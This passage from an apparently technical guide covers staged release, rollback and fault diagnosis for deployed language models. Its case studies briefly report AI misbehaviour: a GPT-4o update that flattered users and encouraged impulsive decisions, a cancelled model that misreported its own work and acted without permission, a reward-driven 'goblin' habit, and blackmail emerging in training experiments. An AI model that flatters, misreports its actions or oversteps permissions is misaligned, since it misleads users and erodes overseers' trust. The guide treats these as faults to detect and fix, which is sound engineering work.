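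The team should assign each user to one version, so that nobody's conversation switches models halfway. It should compare results from users on the new model with results from users on the incumbent in the same week. Checking for a significant difference every day raises the chance of a false positive, as running 20 checks does, so the team should fix the comparison dates in advance. It should still stop the stage at any time if it confirms a severe failure.

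If a canary release produces 3,000 independent conversations without a severe failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. This is the same reasoning we applied to the 300 clean test runs in the previous section. At a million conversations a month, that limit still allows nearly 1,000 severe failures a month. If monitoring detects only half of severe failures, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000. Several conversations with the same person also provide less evidence because they aren't independent, as with rewordings of one question.

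User approval is another weak reason to proceed. Users may like an answer because it flatters them or sounds certain about something false. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably made the flattery worse. Poor ratings are a good reason to stop and investigate, but good ratings shouldn't outweigh a failed check or a reviewer's concern. OpenAI has considered adding an earlier trial stage in which volunteers give direct feedback, which could reveal more than ratings do.

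### Wider use

Each step should last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update to all users over two days, and recognised the problem two days later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a much smaller change, a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's answers. This change also passed internal testing, which found no loss of quality over several weeks, but a broader set of tests after release showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic now promises longer waiting periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable.

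Some faults appear only as traffic grows or the serving system changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If half of those answers had been bad, the average pass rate would have fallen by only 0.4 points, too little for most tests to detect. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic later raised the affected share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic normally releases to a small group first, but that could not have revealed the effect of a later change. The company therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A small team can do something similar by sending a few hundred fixed prompts through the product every day.

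### When anyone can download the weights

A team that publishes its weights can't release them to 2% of users, and it can't take back copies people have already downloaded. It can still get some benefits of a staged release by first offering the model through its own service or to a group of outside testers. The conditions for publishing should be stricter than those for a hosted product, because a later correction reaches only the people who choose to install it.

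The team also loses control of most of the bundle. Users will write their own system prompts, change the sampling settings and leave out any separate safety filter, so the gate should include tests with no system prompt and no filter. Other people will make 4-bit copies, often with a single command. The team can't test them all, but it can publish its own copies in the most popular formats, each with a fingerprint and refusal results measured on that copy. Anyone with the weights can still remove the safety training, so the team has to decide whether the model would be acceptable without it.

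Publishing intermediate checkpoints, as Ai2 does, helps research but also releases models that may never have passed the release checks. The team should label these checkpoints as research versions and make the approved one the default download. It should also keep old versions available under fixed names where that is safe, so that users who find a fault in the new version can return to the one that worked.

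## Rolling back and finding the stage at fault

When a released model fails in use, the team should return users to the previous version before looking for the cause, because diagnosis can take weeks. At a million conversations a month, a fault in 1% of them affects about 330 a day.

### The rollback procedure

After the full release, the stop conditions from the staged rollout can remain as triggers for rollback. Any engineer on duty can still be allowed to act on them, since an unnecessary rollback only leaves users without an improvement for a few days. But if the old version has a serious fault that the new one fixed, the product lead and safety lead need to make the decision, because restricting the new version may be safer than restoring the old one.

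1. Stop all other changes to the product and pause the automatic deletion of logs.
2. Send traffic back to the complete earlier bundle. Restoring only the weights could combine them with a system prompt or template that nobody has tested them with.
3. Check the hashes, then run the fixed daily prompts and compare the answers with those saved before the release. Also run the prompts that exposed the fault. If the fault is still there, the new weights probably didn't cause it.
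4. Tell users what went wrong, on which dates, and which results they should check again.
5. Keep the faulty bundle where investigators can run it and users can't, along with the failed conversations that the team is allowed to store and the settings that produced them.

The second step is quick only if the old bundle is still running somewhere with enough capacity for everyone.

### What a rollback cannot undo

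A rollback doesn't replace weights that people have already downloaded. It also doesn't undo an agent's actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying an invoice. To find and correct those actions, the team needs a log of tool calls that records which model version made each call.

Stored conversations can prolong the fault after a rollback. The restored model reads the earlier part of a conversation, including the faulty model's answers, and may continue in the same style. Notes that the product keeps about a user can also carry the fault into new conversations. The team can start new conversations for affected users and review any notes the faulty version wrote.

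The faulty model's answers may also have entered the training data for the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Nerdy, an optional personality, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

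The cause was a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy prompt. Some of these answers probably became demonstrations, since the SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins.

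OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with that personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. The published evidence doesn't show how much of the habit passed through SFT and how much through reinforcement learning. Either way, restoring an older model would not have cleaned the data. A team that records which model version wrote each example can exclude everything from a faulty release, including users' ratings of it.

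### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. It explained the withdrawal first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in the longer account used in the previous section. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives the order in which users got the old version back.

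| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | The return to the earlier version begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, paying users follow, and OpenAI publishes its first account |
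| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

The Sunday change was a sensible first response, because a new system prompt takes effect quickly and this one removed much of the harm. But it also created another little-tested combination of prompt and weights, so the rollback was still needed. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

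OpenAI released the update because good test results and users' approval outweighed the expert testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not turned that research into release tests.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it described several changes, involving user feedback, memory and newer data, that had each looked beneficial alone but may have increased flattery together. One was the new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change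 at a time.

For the update, OpenAI fine-tuned a base model on ideal responses and then applied reinforcement learning, and its explanation mostly concerns the rewards in that second stage. The case is therefore good evidence of how a release process can miss a fault, but weak evidence about demonstrations. A team that uses only SFT can still end up with a flattering model if its teacher's responses are flattering.

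Besides the new approval rules, OpenAI promised to announce even small updates and to list their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

A decision in September 2026 suggests that behaviour now matters more. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release. The model was less lazy than before, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Because the model was never released, no rollback was needed.

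### Faults outside the weights

Restoring old weights would not have helped with the degraded answers that Anthropic investigated in August and September 2025. The weights were fine, but three faults in the serving system overlapped:

| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | New routing rules from 4 September |
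| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Setting restored on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Late August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices | Earlier code restored on 4 and 12 September, then a new method |

The compiler bug is a good argument for restoring whole bundles. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Restoring the earlier code presumably brought back the workaround too, so it was a safe temporary repair even before the engineers understood the bug. They later switched to an exact method,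 which was slightly slower.

This bug was also hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic suspected that the bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 and restored the earlier code there too, although it never reproduced the bug on that model.

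The routing error affected some users repeatedly while others noticed nothing, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message, though a much smaller share of requests went to the wrong servers. The damage didn't show up in benchmarks partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so a team with similar rules needs an easy way for users to report bad answers.

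In spring 2026, Anthropic traced another set of complaints to three changes in Claude Code. One was the length limit in the system prompt. Another was a lower default for how much the model reasons, which Anthropic reversed after about a month. The third was a bug in sessions left idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once but deleted it on every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.

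Anthropic quickly confirmed that customers who used the models directly, without Claude Code, were not affected, which suggested that the fault was in the product rather than the weights. The deletion bug still took more than a week to find because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. More staff will now use the exact version the public uses.

### Diagnosis from the cheapest test to the most expensive

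The first task is to reproduce the fault with the complete released bundle and the user's full conversation history. This can take many attempts. If a fault appears in 2% of answers, the team needs about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team should estimate how often the fault occurs before going further, because each later test checks whether a change has made it less frequent.

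The next test swaps the serving settings between the new and old versions. Each set of weights should keep its own chat template, or the swap will create a new fault.

| Old weights, new settings | New weights, old settings | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Faulty | Training and its data |
| Faulty | Good | Serving |
| Good | Good | The combination, such as a 4-bit format that the new weights don't tolerate |
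| Faulty | Faulty | Two separate faults, or a cause outside both, such as a change in what users ask |

If the new weights seem to be at fault, the team should compare the token strings from training and serving before it blames the data. The comparison takes minutes and finds template and stop-token faults.

After that, the team tests earlier checkpoints, including the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt. A fault present in the base model comes from pretraining. One that appears only after preference training or reinforcement learning doesn't come from SFT alone. Google DeepMind used this kind of comparison to trace Gemini's safety behaviour to pretraining and SFT. If the fault appears suddenly between two SFT checkpoints, the training examples used between them are worth reading, though earlier examples may have contributed.

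Retraining comes last because it takes the most time and compute. The team trains small models, or the full-size model for short runs, without some of the data sources. A control run on all the sources must first reproduce the fault. Otherwise, its absence from the other runs isn't evidence that the omitted sources caused it.

### One faulty source among seventeen

Suppose the mixture has 17 sources, as Rufus-Air's did, and exactly one causes the fault. Leaving out one source at a time could take 16 training runs. Leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time takes at most five, because five yes-or-no results can distinguish 32 cases.

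The five runs can also take place at the same time. The team numbers the sources from 1 to 17 and writes each number as a sum of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Run 1 leaves out every source whose sum includes 1, run 2 every source whose sum includes 2, and runs 3, 4 and 5 do the same for 4, 8 and 16. Source 11 is 8 + 2 + 1, so if it is the culprit, the fault disappears in runs 1, 2 and 4. The pattern of results identifies the source, but only if the cause really is a single source:

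| Real cause | Runs in which the fault disappears | Source the pattern indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Source 11 | 1, 2 and 4 | 11, correctly |
| Sources 6 and 11, either of which is enough | 2 | 2, wrongly |
| Sources 6 and 11, which cause the fault only together | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 15, wrongly |
| All the sources, for example because they share a teacher | None | None |

Halving one step at a time has the same weakness. When two sources are in different halves, removing either half leaves the fault in place if each source is enough to cause it, and removes the fault if both are needed. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update fits this pattern, since no single change looked harmful.

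The team can catch both wrong answers in the table with a sixth run that leaves out only the indicated source, because in both cases the fault will remain. This check also helps catch errors caused by random variation. If each of the first five runs has a 95% chance of giving the right result, all five will be right only 77% of the time. When the fault rate is low or unstable, the team should repeat each run with several seeds.

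Inherited traits are harder to trace because there may be no faulty source. When Google DeepMind mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of responses from Gemini. A smaller share was enough to produce blackmail. Removing sources works when the fault depends on a few particular examples, but fails when any large enough part of the data can produce it.

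DeepMind's alternative is to replace responses instead of removing prompts. In its experiments, this eliminated traits that remained after dropping the same prompts. Replacement keeps the prompts and the size of the dataset constant, so the team can change most of the responses without leaving a small dataset that the model overfits. It also changes the trained model more than removal does, which makes the effect easier to measure. The five-run design still works if the team replaces the responses in each group of sources, but it needs a second teacher without the trait. If replacing every response makes no difference, the likely causes are the prompts and the base model.

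A repaired model is a new candidate and has to pass the whole release gate, with the fault added as a permanent test.

| Symptom | Likely stage | Deciding test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers that don't stop | Tokenising or serving | Compare the stop tokens, then measure the loss on end-of-turn tokens | Correct the stop setting, or fix the loss mask and retrain |
| Good scores in the team's tests, worse answers in the product | Serving | Compare token IDs for one conversation in both systems | Use the same template and system prompt in both |
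| Stray characters, or errors that come and go | Serving | Run the same weights on the earlier serving code at several batch sizes | Restore the earlier code |
| Fewer refusals in the 4-bit copy only | Conversion for release | Run the refusal tests on the original weights | Choose another format |
| Long answers that break off | Tokenising or serving | Compare training lengths and the output limit with the answers | Raise the limit, and retrain if it cut examples |
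| Earlier context ignored | Packing | Compare an example's loss alone and in a packed sequence | Pass the boundaries to the attention program and retrain |
| An old ability lost, the new task still good | Training | Test earlier checkpoints with worked examples in the prompt | Use an earlier checkpoint, or add replay |
| Failures on one kind of request | Collecting or filtering | Count such examples before and after each filter | Restore or add examples and retrain |
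| The same odd habit on unrelated topics | Choice of teacher | Replace the responses with another teacher's in a small run | Generate new responses |
| More flattery despite good scores | SFT data or a later training stage | Compare the SFT checkpoint with the final model | Change the responses or the rewards |
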